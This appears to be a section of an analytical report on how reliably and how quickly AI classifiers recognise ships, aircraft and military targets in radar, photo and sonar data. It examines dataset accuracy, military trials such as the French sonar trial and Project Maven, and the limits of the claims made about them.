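Overall accuracy concealed poor performance on some ship types. A network called Prithvi, with a classifier trained on OpenSARShip, was 64.5% accurate on FUSARShip. It correctly labelled 99.8% of the cargo ships but none of the tankers or fishing vessels. Labelling every ship "cargo" would have been just as accurate, because cargo ships make up 64.5% of that dataset. Even SARDet100K's 76% accuracy on OpenSARShip is only three percentage points better than labelling every ship there "cargo".

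Photographs taken from the shore or from another ship show far more of a ship than a radar image does. Researchers designing a surveillance system for the Croatian Adriatic collected 2,915 such photographs, about half from the internet and half their own, and sorted them into ten vessel types plus a class for everything else. They used 2,444 for training, 271 for choosing between methods and 200 for the final test. The chosen classifier got 173 of the 200 right, or 86.5%.

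The success rate in that test ranged from 67% for cargo ships and special-purpose vessels to 100% for sailing vessels, with 87% for military ships. When the researchers compared methods on the 271 images, the typical mistake was to call a cargo ship a tanker or a passenger ship. With only 200 test images, chance could move the overall figure by about five percentage points either way. The choice of classes also matters, because the researchers put submarines in the non-vessel class with buoys and docks, so the correct answer for a submarine was "not a vessel".

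*Automatic Classification Using Machine Learning for Non-Conventional Vessels on Inland Waters* gives an older example of accuracy falling on new images. Its classifier was nearly 90% accurate on the researchers' own images of four vessel types, but 63% accurate on a real database with six. The two extra types explain some of the drop, because they give the classifier more ways to be wrong, but the study did not separate their effect from that of the new images.

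### Telling aircraft types apart

Parked aircraft are easier to recognise in sharp overhead images than ships are in coarse radar images. Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FAMA-DET*, trained a detector to find and name 20 types of military aircraft, including the F-16, the B-52 and the Tu-160. They used MAR20, a dataset of 3,842 Google Earth images from 60 military airfields. They split the 1,331 images in its official training set into 931 for training, 133 for validation and 267 for testing.

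The detector's precision was 83.3% and its recall 79.4%, so about one in six of its detections was wrong and it missed or misnamed about one in five aircraft. Precision would probably be lower at a civil airport, where few aircraft belong to the 20 types it identifies. The detector processed about 110 images a second.

Papers on detectors usually lead with a different measure, mean average precision (mAP). It summarises precision over the whole range of score cut-offs and then averages the result over the classes. A detection counts as correct only if its box $A$ overlaps the true box $B$ by enough, measured as

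$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. With a required overlap of 50% (mAP50), Ma and colleagues' detector scored 86.6%. Averaged over stricter requirements up to 95% (mAP50-95), it scored 65.5%. The stricter measure matters for someone measuring wingspan from the box but much less for someone who only wants to know the type.

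The researchers then ran the detector, without further training, on a second dataset of 5,486 images from several satellites. Its mAP50 rose to 93.3%. The second dataset has only four broad categories (fighters, bombers, early-warning aircraft and civil aircraft), so calling an F-15 an F-16 no longer counts as an error, and the higher score doesn't show that the detector worked better on unfamiliar images. The stricter mAP50-95 fell to 55.1%, so the boxes fitted less well. All 20 types in the training data are military, and Ma and colleagues don't explain how they scored the detector's answers for civil aircraft, so the 93.3% is weak evidence that it can tell an airliner from a bomber.

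The paper also doesn't report which types the detector confused, but it cites a comparison of three detector designs on 43 categories of military aircraft, in which all three confused some classes with others.

Inkstick's *Deep Dive* describes a study with a much higher score on an easier task, sorting images into tanks, self-propelled artillery, transport aeroplanes, transport helicopters and assault helicopters. The researchers trained their networks on 6,197 of the 7,747 images and tested them on the other 1,550. The best network was 98.83% accurate, making about 18 mistakes, almost all of them between the two kinds of helicopter.

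Two of the five categories are land vehicles, and tanks are easy to tell from aeroplanes. The only hard distinction was between assault and transport helicopters, where a mistake could also matter most. If helicopters made up two-fifths of the test images and accounted for nearly all the errors, their error rate would be close to 3%, compared with 1.2% overall.

A decision tree, a simple method that usually does badly on photographs, reached 90% on the same images. This suggests the images were easy to classify, perhaps because aircraft appear against the sky and tanks against the ground. The network's 98.83% is therefore not evidence that it is better than the Croatian classifier, which scored 86.5% but had to distinguish 11 classes, several of which look alike.

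### Why scores fall outside the test

Test images can be too similar to the training images. If a photographer takes ten pictures of the same ship and the developers divide their collection at random, the training and test sets will probably each contain some of the ten. The classifier can then score well by recognising that ship, its berth or the light that day. If 30% of the test images are near-copies of training images, which the classifier always gets right, and it gets 80% of the rest right, its measured accuracy will be 86%.

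Ma and colleagues guarded against this by keeping all images of an airfield in the same part of the split. Inkstick doesn't describe how the helicopter study divided its images. That study's network was designed to use image sequences, so if the dataset included successive frames, a random split could have put nearly identical ones in both the training and test sets.

The same problem affects tests of classifiers that recognise vessels by sound. Suppose a navy records 20 ships for ten minutes each and cuts the recordings into 4,000 three-second clips. If it splits the clips at random, every ship will almost certainly be in both the training and the test set, and a classifier can succeed by recognising one ship's engine or the background noise on the day of the recording. To test whether the classifier can recognise a tanker it wasn't trained on, the navy has to keep all recordings of some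 ships out of training. Ideally it would also test with recordings from a different place and season, because the state of the water affects the sound.

Small objects and coarse images limit any classifier's accuracy. Most vessels in the xView3 data are shorter than 40 metres, and the images have one pixel for every 10 metres, so a typical vessel is at most about four pixels long. Sharper images help only if the whole system preserves their resolution. *Explaining raw data complexity to improve satellite onboard processing* (2025) started with a dataset of 53 vessel classes labelled at a resolution of 0.5 metres. Its own processing was limited to 2 metres, at which its models could not classify small vessels accurately, so it kept only the six largest classes. That was reasonable for comparing ways of processing images aboard a satellite, but its scores do not measure accuracy on the small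 boats it excluded.

Sea clutter, the radar echo from waves, varies between images with the wind. The traditional detection method flags pixels that are unusually bright compared with the water around them. Paolo, Lin and colleagues write that this is hard to automate on a large scale because the statistics of the surrounding water differ between images. They gave entrants wind and depth maps and two versions of each radar image. One version records only echoes whose polarisation (the direction in which the wave vibrates) changed on reflection. Ships stand out better in this version because they change the polarisation far more than flat water does. Clutter also affects aircraft detection. Ma and colleagues' starting model responded to rooftops that resembled fuselages.

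Researchers often remove rare classes from a dataset before testing. OpenSARShip originally had 5,673 objects in 68 classes, but *A Combined CNN-LSTM Network for Ship Classification on SAR Images* explains that researchers usually keep only the most common classes because the others have too few examples to learn from. When a rare class is kept, its score can be almost meaningless. *Enhancing Maritime Domain Awareness on Inland Waterways* (2025) reports F1 scores of 0.965 for bulk carriers and 0.950 for cargo ships in satellite images of rivers, but the test set had 37 bulk carriers and only two cargo ships. The software found both cargo ships, but a classifier that finds only half of all cargo ships would also find both in one test out of four.

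In use, a classifier will still encounter ships of classes that were dropped from its test. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* simulated this by leaving one class out of training and checking whether the classifier was more uncertain about those ships than about the rest. The result is the probability that a randomly chosen ship of the unknown class gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen ship of a known class, so 50% is chance. When tankers were left out, the best result was 88% on FUSARShip but 58% on OpenSARShip. An agency therefore can't assume that an uncertainty warning that works on one satellite's images will work on another's.

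The xView3 test was also easier than working in new waters would be, because its final images came from four regions that the training images also covered (the Adriatic, the Gulf of Guinea, Iceland and Norway). Even among these regions, small vessels were harder to find in the Adriatic than elsewhere, which Paolo, Lin and colleagues suggest may be because more boats there have non-metal hulls. A coastguard whose waters are full of wooden or fibreglass boats would probably miss more of them than the average score implies. The Croatian photograph classifier would also need retraining on local images before use in another region, according to its developers.

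### Wrong labels and human agreement

A classifier's score also depends on whether the test dataset's labels are correct. Suppose there are two classes, and the labels and the classifier are each right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, the classifier will appear to be right only about 90% of the time. But if the labellers and the classifier mistake the same rocks for ships, those errors count as successes and inflate the score.

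The xView3 organisers took unusual care over their labels. Professional labellers marked about 176,000 objects in 437 images and rated their confidence from "absolutely sure" to "mostly guessing". Separately, software detected objects and matched them to AIS positions. A vessel got a high-confidence label only if the software and the labellers agreed, and the final ranking left out low-confidence labels. This made the remaining labels more reliable but also removed some of the objects an operator would find most doubtful.

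The training images had labels only from the software, which had trouble finding vessels close to shore. Entrants who relied on those labels were training their models to ignore some of the ships that the models had to find in the final test, which may partly explain the low near-shore scores. In the final test, 45% of the labels came from people alone. But Paolo, Lin and colleagues write that it is often impossible to tell a fishing vessel from another vessel by eye in these images, so the fishing labels had to come from AIS.

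The confidence ratings compare people with software. They don't measure how often two analysts working separately would give the same object the same label, which we need to know to judge the classifier. If two experts agree on 95% of objects, a classifier that matches one of them on 77% is clearly worse than an expert. If they agree on only 75%, the classifier may already be as good as an expert, and the remaining disagreements may be due more to the images than to the software. The organisers could have measured this by giving some of the images to two labellers.

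Finally, none of these tests were designed to measure resistance to deception. An opponent can use decoys or change a ship's appearance, and will do so where it expects the classifier to fail. A classifier's average score on ordinary traffic doesn't measure how easily an opponent can fool it.

### Company claims

Companies also publish accuracy figures, usually with less detail than researchers do. ICEYE, which operates radar satellites, and SATIM, which makes software for analysing radar images, claim an accuracy of "over 90 percent" for their joint product. As with Prithvi, a high accuracy may mainly reflect the mix of ships in the test.

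To check the claim, a buyer would need the list of classes, the number of test objects in each and a confusion matrix. The buyer would also need to know whether the 90% covers all ships in the images or only those that the software detected, whether the test included ships and regions absent from the training data, and who decided the correct answers. The buyer could learn most of this from a trial on images of its own waters, with labels that the company has not seen.

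Lockheed Martin has publicised a flight test of AI that recognises targets in SAR images. Unlike a dataset, a flight test can show that the software runs on an aircraft and works with a real sensor. But to estimate an error rate from the flight, an outsider would need to know how many targets and harmless ships the aircraft passed, how many of each the software flagged, and whether the developers knew in advance which ships would be there. If the software classified ten out of ten ships correctly, for example, its true accuracy could still be as low as about 75%.

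## Time saved in military trials and operations

The best-documented military time saving comes from a French Navy trial, in which software helped cut the analysis of 12 days of sonar recordings from more than 40 working days to about six. The AUKUS partners (Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States), Ukraine and the US geospatial agency also claim that AI speeds up the search for submarines, vehicles and other objects. All four claims come from organisations that use or sponsor the software, and none included an error rate.

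| Who made the claim | Claimed saving | Stage of the work | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| French Navy, 2024 | More than 40 working days cut to about six | Sorting and analysing sonar recordings | Two analysts without the software |
| AUKUS partners, from 2025 | "Quicker", with no figure | Analysing sonobuoy data for a patrol aircraft | Human operators alone |
| Ukraine, 2026 | Up to 90% of analysts' time | Searching photos and videos | Not stated |
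| US geospatial agency, 2025–26 | Up to 80% less time | Varies between statements | The models' own speed a year earlier, or not stated |

### The French sonar trial

At CIRA, the French Navy's acoustic centre in Toulon, specialists nicknamed "golden ears" analyse underwater recordings from submarines, frigates and aircraft. Since 2021 CIRA has worked with Preligens, a French company whose software French military intelligence was already using on satellite images.

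Two analysts need more than 40 working days to review 12 days of recordings from the waters off Toulon. The Preligens demonstrator extracted the useful signals from the same recordings in four to five hours, and people then needed another five to six days to analyse them. The centre's head, Vincent Magnan, presented these results in May 2024, and Defense News reported them.

Assuming an eight-hour working day, the machine's step takes a little over half a day and the whole job takes about six days. This is roughly seven times faster than before (between 6.0 and 7.3 times, if the old job took exactly 40 days).

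The gain for the machine's step alone is much larger. Magnan did not say how long people take to extract the signals by hand, but if the later analysis takes five to six days either way, extraction must have taken about 34 of the 40 days. The machine, which took 4.5 hours, would then be about 60 times faster. Dividing the full 40 days by 4.5 hours would give a misleading 71-fold gain, because it compares the whole job with only part of it.

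The sevenfold figure holds if the 40 days are elapsed time and two analysts also work on the extracted signals. If only one analyst does that later work, the saving in labour is about 15-fold. If the 40 days are instead the two analysts' combined total, and both then spend five to six days on the extracted signals, the saving is only three- to fourfold.

Forty working days are eight weeks, so without the software CIRA would need almost five pairs of analysts to keep up with one continuous recording of this kind. With the software, one pair can get through 12 days of sound in under nine calendar days.

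The volume of data is growing faster than that, however. CIRA collected about 1 terabyte of acoustic data in 2020 and about 10 in 2024, and it expects 100 or more by 2030. If the work also grows tenfold, analysts with a sevenfold gain from software would still have about one and a half times as much to do in 2030 as they would have had in 2024 without it.

### Why human review caps the gain

Let $f$ be the share of a job that a machine takes over, measured by how long people used to spend on it, and let $s$ be how many times faster the machine does that share. If the old job took one unit of time, the machine's part now takes $f/s$ and the human part still takes $1-f$. The total speed-up is therefore

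$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+\frac{f}{s}}$$

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. In the French trial, $f$ is about 0.86 and $s$ is about 60, which gives an overall speedup of 6.6, the middle of the range above.

Making the software another ten times faster would raise the total speedup only to 7.2, and software that took no time would raise it to 7.3, because analysts would still need five to six days. Halving the analysts' time would raise it to 12. CIRA would therefore gain more from helping its analysts than from buying faster computers. For example, it could group all the signals from one ship so that an analyst can judge them together.

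The formula assumes that the software creates no extra work for people. If it also flagged harmless noises that took the analysts four more days to dismiss, the gain would fall from almost seven to four. The five to six days in the trial presumably include some such checking, but a busier stretch of sea could require more.

Missed signals can make the job look faster. Magnan said the software filters out the "almost useless" part of the sound and leaves the useful part to people. If it filters out a submarine's faint sound, the analysts have less to listen to and finish sooner, and nobody notices the mistake. The time figures are therefore hard to interpret without the software's recall, which is the share of real signals it keeps. Magnan called the results "very encouraging" and said the software could distinguish hobby boats from commercial vessels and count propeller blades, but he gave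 no accuracy rate for either task.

CIRA could measure recall by having two analysts review all 12 days of recordings without seeing the software's output, then checking how many of the analysts' signals the software had kept. This would take another 40 working days, and the recordings probably contain too few submarines to measure recall for them reliably. Mixing recorded submarine sounds into the sea noise would give a larger but artificial sample.

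### From the archive to the submarine

The trial measured how fast CIRA can work through an archive, but a submarine crew needs an answer while the contact is still nearby. According to Magnan, a French sonar operator in the early 2000s could hear contacts up to about 20 kilometres away and followed 10 at once. By 2020, an operator could hear contacts more than 200 kilometres away and followed about 100 at once.

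Computing time is unlikely to prevent live use, since the demonstrator processed 288 hours of sound in 4 to 5 hours, about 60 times faster than it was recorded. Analysts' time is scarcer. At the trial's rate, two analysts spend about nine minutes on the extracted signals for every hour of recording. That is manageable on a watch if the signals arrive evenly, but much less so if several ships appear at once. The software would also have to classify a contact from the sound received so far, while an analyst in Toulon can listen to the rest of the recording.

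The navy planned to connect the software to a live sensor and test it aboard a submarine by the end of 2024, then deploy it in 2025. Cols Bleus (2025), the navy's magazine, described a combat scenario in which AI aboard ships analyses sonar and radar data together. The scenario does not mention the Preligens software, so it is not evidence that the navy kept to the schedule.

### Sonobuoy algorithms on the P-8A

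The P-8A Poseidon is a patrol aircraft that hunts submarines by dropping sonobuoys, floating devices that pick up underwater sound and radio it to the crew. The AUKUS partners jointly developed algorithms that analyse this sound. An Australian P-8A carried them for the first time during Exercise Talisman Sabre in July 2025.

The evidence on speed consists of statements by the developers and their sponsors. In the Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025), Captain Adam Allica, who leads the Australian military side of the project, says the models are designed to let crews find and identify adversaries more quickly than human operators could alone. A later overview by the department describes a result rather than an aim, stating that the algorithms allow forces to find submarines more quickly than human operators could alone. Neither page gives a time, a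 number of contacts or an error rate.

The team had tested new versions of the algorithms "against each other" in a US Navy exercise in March 2025. Such a test can show which version is best, but not how much any of them helps a crew. "Human operators alone" are not the right baseline either, because patrol aircraft already have systems that process sonobuoy data. UK Defence Journal quotes a British minister describing the joint algorithm as support for those systems. A fair trial would give the same recordings to crews with the existing equipment and to crews that also had the algorithms.

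Britain has not yet flown the AUKUS partners' algorithms on its P-8 aircraft. The UK Ministry of Defence's *AUKUS* (2026), a written answer to Parliament of 2 June, said that the partners had developed algorithms for their P-8s. The next day a member of parliament asked whether the Royal Air Force had deployed AI on its own P-8s. Pollard (2026), in *Boeing P-8*, replied for the ministry on 10 June that it planned to fly the algorithms on the RAF's aircraft "in the future", and that Britain was meanwhile receiving data and lessons from its partners' use.

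Faster analysis speeds up only part of a submarine hunt, but even a small saving can be valuable because the submarine is moving. Suppose a crew has one position for a submarine and needs an hour to get the next, with 45 minutes spent dropping buoys and waiting for sound and 15 spent interpreting it. Interpreting the sound five times faster cuts the hour to 48 minutes, which makes the whole process only 1.25 times faster. But a submarine travelling at 10 knots can then be at most 8 nautical miles from its old position instead of 10, so the area it could be in is 36% smaller.

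Errors could easily cancel this benefit. If the algorithm misclassifies a trawler as a submarine, the crew wastes time and some of the aircraft's limited supply of buoys on the trawler while the submarine moves away.

### Image searches in Ukraine

In August 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said that AI saves its analysts up to 90% of the time they spend looking for signs of the enemy in photos and videos, according to UNN's *The Ministry of Defense stated that AI saves up to 90%*. The software finds enemy positions and equipment, and a person makes the final decision to strike. The evidence mainly concerns land targets. UNN does not report who measured the saving, how long the analysts took before, or how often the software is wrong.

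A 90% saving makes this stage ten times faster, though "up to" means the typical saving is smaller. The ministry also said that AI greatly speeds up the whole chain from detecting a target to assessing the result of the strike, but gave no figure. If searching images took half the time in the chain, a 90% saving there would make the whole chain 1.8 times faster, and even an instant search would only double its speed.

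A saving of this size also limits how many images people can look at. Suppose analysts used to look at every image and now look only at those that the software flags. If $q$ is the share flagged and an analyst spends $k$ times as long on a flagged image as on an ordinary one before, then

$$\text{time saved} = 1 - qk$$

If analysts review flagged images at the old pace ($k = 1$), the software can flag at most one image in ten to save 90% of their time. If they spend four times as long on each flagged image, as in the earlier tanker example, it can flag at most one in forty. Having people skim the rest would make missed targets less likely, but spending even a tenth of the usual time on each unflagged image would reduce the 90% saving to 81% when $k = 1$.

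A developer can increase the time saved by making the software flag fewer images. Suppose 200 of 10,000 images show enemy equipment. At one setting the software flags 1,000 images, 180 of them correctly, which cuts review time by 90% and misses 20 targets. At a stricter setting it flags 500, 140 of them correctly, which cuts review time by 95% and misses 60. The second setting would look better on the ministry's measure even if the first were better for the soldiers who depend on the software.

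### Detection times at the US geospatial agency

The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) runs NGA Maven, which detects objects in satellite images and other imagery for US forces. In *National Security Space Programs*, testimony to Congress, the agency's deputy director said the military's combatant commands report that Maven has cut detection time "by as much as 80 percent in some cases" (Markham, 2026). The testimony does not say how the commands timed detection, what they compared Maven with, or whether the objects were ships, aircraft or vehicles.

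A year earlier, the agency's director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, had used the same percentage for a different comparison. He told The Cipher Brief that latency had improved 80% in a year, and that the best measure was how quickly the agency ran inference (running its trained models on new imagery). That figure compares the machines with their own speed a year before, so it does not show how much faster they are than people.

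Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* (2025) defines the latency in Whitworth's claim more broadly, as the time between an object's appearance and its detection as a potential target. In *2025 HASC Testimony on National Security Space Programs*, Whitworth (2025) applies "as much as 80 percent" to the "targeting workflow", which also includes work by people. He adds that a targeting cell in one exercise cut the time between sensing a target and engaging it from hours to minutes. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) reports the same exercise and a claim that 20 people using Maven had matched a 2,000-person cell from 2003.

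These statements can't all describe the same measurement. Running the models five times faster would cut the workflow's total time by 80% only if running the models were the entire workflow. Defense Daily's *NGA’s Latency For Imagery Improves But More Data Requires More Compute* describes the processing as "80 percent faster", which taken literally means 1.8 times as fast, or a 44% cut in time rather than 80%.

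The increase in analysts' output is smaller. According to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*, they sorted through 40% more imagery in a year with help from computer vision. Markham testified that automated tools do about 30% of basic analytic work, which may explain why the gain was not larger. With $f$ at 0.3, the speed-up formula gives 1.32 for machines that are five times faster than people and 1.43 for machines that take no time. These results may be close to 1.4 by coincidence, since the 40% and 30% figures come from different statements and may cover different tools. Analysts may also have worked longer hours. But the formula shows that a fivefold gain in detection is compatible with a 40% gain in output.

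The agency has said little in public about errors. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* states that Maven has helped the commands in part by improving the models' accuracy to match or exceed human performance in detection, classification and tracking, but it gives no figures and describes no test. Whitworth told Defense One that his analysts always look for corroboration before they treat an identification as positive. This takes additional time that a figure for detection time does not include.

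According to Whitworth's testimony, a commercial service that the agency provides located more than 2,400 "vessels of interest" in the South China Sea between July and November 2024. This figure shows that the service can locate ships in large numbers, but not how long each result took or how many of the vessels were correctly labeled.

The agency's current director testified in *Defense Intelligence Enterprise Posture* (Bredenkamp, 2026) that the volume of data it takes in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032. If analysts kept their 40% gain and the work grew in proportion to the data, the agency would need more than twice as many analyst hours as before the gain, or would have to leave more imagery unexamined. For the same staff to handle three times the data, machines would have to do at least two-thirds of the work, even if they did it instantly.

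## Accuracy in field use

Organisations that use classifiers in the field publish much more about speed than about errors. Reporters have obtained several accuracy figures for Project Maven, the US programme discussed above. These range from 10% to about 80%, depending on the place and date, and mostly concern vehicles, people and buildings on land. For ships, most of the published evidence comes from civilian services that search satellite images and have no complete list of the ships that were actually there.

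### How often Maven is right

The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video that its analysts had no time to watch. The name now covers both the models that label objects and the Maven Smart System, a Palantir map display that combines those labels with other intelligence and routes strike requests to commanders. Accuracy figures are for the models, and staffing figures are for the whole system.

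In tests reported in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. These figures come from *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg reporting. If they measure recall, Maven missed two and a half times as many objects as the analysts (40% against 16%). The summary does not give the false-alarm rates, the kinds of object or the time the analysts had.

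Having a figure for human accuracy is unusual. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book about Maven in 2026, told The Wire China that the team struggled to test its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for people. Most of the other figures also come from her reporting. She gave the Ukrainian range and the Philippine result in that interview, and the 70% for Afghanistan comes from *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of her book. The earliest figure is in Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which credits Defense One.

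| Setting | Reported success | What the models had to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East, December 2017 | About 80% | People, vehicles and types of building |
| Afghanistan | 70% | Not fully specified, but included people |
| Philippines | 30% or lower | Unfamiliar objects against green jungle |
| Ukraine, 2022, before retraining | 10–30% | Russian tanks and other equipment, often in snow |
| Tests reported in 2024 | About 60% | Not specified |

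The objects, the sensors and probably the scoring differ from row to row, so the table does not show that Maven got worse over time. The fall in accuracy from Afghanistan to the Philippines is the most informative comparison. According to the review, the same models went from dusty yellow ground to thick jungle, a case of domain shift. In Ukraine the models failed to recognise tanks and could not tell an intact tank from one whose turret had been blown off, so they were no use for checking whether a strike had worked.

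The team then collected satellite images of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and its suppliers retrained the models. Manson says the scores began to recover but this took time, which an army may not have in the first days of a war. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a milder case in the 18th Airborne Corps, where soldiers noticed an algorithm doing worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. The corps and its suppliers worked in 90-day cycles of development and testing, so an accuracy figure could be out of date within months.

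### False detections on land

A model can have a high success rate and still make many false detections. In 2017, when the models were supposedly about 80% accurate, they also labelled clouds as flying school buses, according to *Point, click, destroy*. Both reports can be true if testers counted only how many real vehicles got the right label, because mislabelled clouds would not affect that score.

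In an interview with Hendrix (2026) for *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson described an early field trial in Somalia. The software processed each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off, and it marked so many things that the analysts soon stopped using it. A specialist then worked with the analysts to adjust how the software displayed its results, and the software later detected a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen.

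Because of the flicker, measured accuracy also depends on whether it is counted per frame or per truck. A model that recognises a truck in 60% of frames may still mark it at least once in almost every pass, so its success rate per truck could be far higher than its rate per frame. Its false detections accumulate over the frames in the same way.

According to the review, Maven was still making ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it arrived in Ukraine. In a square 30 kilometres on each side, that is 9,000 false detections, which would take an analyst 25 hours to dismiss at ten seconds each. The review also reports that Maven found more than 260 potential targets for Ukraine on one day in 2022. Even if 260 real targets had all been in that square, fewer than 3% of the detections there would have been correct.

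A rate of ten false detections per square kilometre would be unworkable at sea. The Sentinel-1 images in the xView3 competition each cover about 44,000 square kilometres, so a single image would produce about 440,000 false detections, more than all the detections Skylight's four services produced in a week. Satellite services for ships depend on open water having far fewer confusing objects than a battlefield.

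### Maven at sea

Maven has also found ships in operations, but nobody has published an error rate for these detections. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in February 2024 that it had helped locate surface vessels in the Red Sea and rocket launchers in Yemen. In Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*, she said that the command used Maven to find possible targets but not to verify them, that a person checked every step, and that "it tends to be pretty obvious when something is off".

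That is reassuring when Maven labels a cloud as a bus, but less so when a fishing boat resembles an attack craft, and it does not cover targets that Maven never marked. The stakes had also risen since the programme began. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, AI experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a problem where lives were not at stake and occasional failures would not be disastrous. By the time of Moore's interview, the algorithms had helped narrow down targets for more than 85 air strikes.

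In 2023 the Maven team began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) reports the result, which officials showed to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the summer of 2025. The algorithms could "sometimes" recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was still not where anyone would want it, but gave no percentage. Some drone boats have only one camera, and a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking.

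The team also had trouble getting training data for a submarine-hunting algorithm because the hard drives on P-8 patrol aircraft were wiped after each mission, the review reports. The navy resisted but eventually supplied the data, and the team added hundreds of thousands of inputs from ships, buoys, ports and other sources. The review does not report how well the algorithm worked.

Officials told Manson that an algorithm can be less accurate at sea than in a city and still be usable. In a war, they reason, commercial ships would have had time to leave a declared area, so almost everything still there would be hostile and the software would only need to detect that something was present. In decision-theory terms, the argument relies on a high base rate of hostile ships and on false alarms doing little harm. It fails if a merchant ship stays, and it does little to protect friendly warships,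 which would be in the same area.

### Why a machine that misses more can find more

The chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Keeping up would therefore take about 31,000 analysts. No agency has that many to spare, so people never look at most of the images, and their accuracy on those is effectively zero.

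Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 images show a rocket launcher, and the analysts have time to examine 5,000. If they choose images at random, about 50 will show a launcher, and at 84% accuracy they will recognise about 42.

Now suppose a machine searches all 100,000 images first and finds 60% of the launchers. If one in ten of its flags is correct, it produces 6,000 flags. The analysts examine 5,000 of the flagged images, about 500 of which contain launchers, and recognise 420. They find ten times as many launchers as they would in the same time without the machine, even though it is worse than they are at recognising a launcher.

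The gain comes entirely from precision. A flagged image is ten times as likely to show a launcher as a random one (10% against 1%). If precision were 1%, the analysts would find 42 launchers, the same number as without the machine. Raising the machine's recall from 60% to 84% would not help if precision stayed at 10%, because the analysts already have more flags than they can check. So a commander cannot judge from the 60% and 84% figures whether Maven is useful without also knowing its precision, which the summary of the tests does not give.

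The comparison with random images also overstates the machine's advantage, because analysts usually know something about where to look. If good intelligence let them pick 5,000 images containing 600 of the launchers, they would recognise 504 without any software. The machine is most useful where people have no such leads, such as when searching for ships in the open ocean.

Having people review only the flagged images is also risky. The 400 launchers that the machine misses probably have something in common. They may be the camouflaged ones, or all those in snow, and an opponent who learns this can hide every launcher the same way.

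Machines can also be faster on a single scene. The review describes a drone strike that US forces were about to launch when an analyst saw that a shepherd had walked into view. The analyst took 40 seconds to notice him, while Maven, tested later on the same video, took less than one second. But this is only one incident, and the testers already knew that a person had found it difficult. A fair test would include video with nobody in it, to measure how often Maven detects a person who is not there.

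### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The claim that about 20 people with Maven can do the work of more than 2,000 comes from Probasco's report for a Washington research centre. The report compares the 18th Airborne Corps with the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had a reputation as the most efficient in US military history. Probasco's team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon staff and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. The report says the corps matched the older cell's performance but does not define performance or give supporting figures. CSIS quotes the same passage, so its article is not independent confirmation.

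The corps achieved this in exercises with practice targets, while the 2003 cell worked in a war. Satellites, communications and weapons also improved over the twenty years between them. The hundredfold difference therefore can't be credited to image recognition, even if the staffing ratio is right.

Much of the gain in speed probably comes from putting all the data in one place. CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Maven in its early years, as saying that people once spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Taken literally, these figures imply that eliminating the collection work would make the job 33 times faster even without a classifier, whereas a perfect, instant classifier would save only 3% of the time if the collection work stayed the same.

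Probasco also reports that army leaders hope firing units will make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour. This goal includes decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. If 20 people split the decisions evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. That might be enough time to reject a rock labelled as a tank, but not to check flight plans or wait for a second image.

Later claims are about targets per day. GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added large language models (the technology behind chatbots) and 5,000 afterwards. *Point, click, destroy* attributes the fivefold gain to an official at the US geospatial agency, but describes the 5,000 as targets that America could "identify and hit". Processing a target is very different from hitting it, so nobody can compare the number with the army's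 goal without knowing which it measures.

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System. Manson, who reports that US forces used Maven in the war, told Hendrix that the number of strikes is not necessarily due to AI. It also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are available and how many targets planners chose before the war.

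CSIS writes that the system can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour, but it gives no error rate. If 2% of targets were wrong, going from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day would raise daily mistakes from 20 to 100. The error rate might also rise. GZERO Media reports Manson's view that the pace is eroding people's ability to cross-check.

### Finding vessels from space

Civilian services are more open about their methods. Global Fishing Watch and Skylight both run neural networks on Sentinel-1 radar images. The public data in Global Fishing Watch's *Vessel Detections Dataset from Sentinel-1 SAR* run from 2017 to five days ago. A ship at 10 knots could travel 1,200 nautical miles in five days, so the dataset suits research on where fleets fish. A coastguard that wants to intercept a vessel needs newer data, closer to Skylight's delay of five hours.

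The Global Fishing Watch study behind this dataset used 2 petabytes of imagery covering more than 15% of the ocean between 2017 and 2021, according to Eco-Business' *AI, satellite data reveal true extent of unmonitored fishing, ocean industry*. The study detected over 90% of vessels at least 50 metres long, but a smaller share of shorter ones. The nearest equivalent figure for Skylight is its F1 score of 0.73 in the xView3 competition. Skylight's live service is tuned to avoid false alarms, so it probably produces fewer of them but misses more ships than a model tuned for the best F1 score.

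Comparing new images with old ones, as Skylight does, removes many false alarms from rocks, oil platforms and wind turbines, but could also remove a ship that has been at anchor for weeks. It does not help with whitecaps, wakes or drifting ice. An analyst has to judge those from their shape or the weather, or wait for another image.

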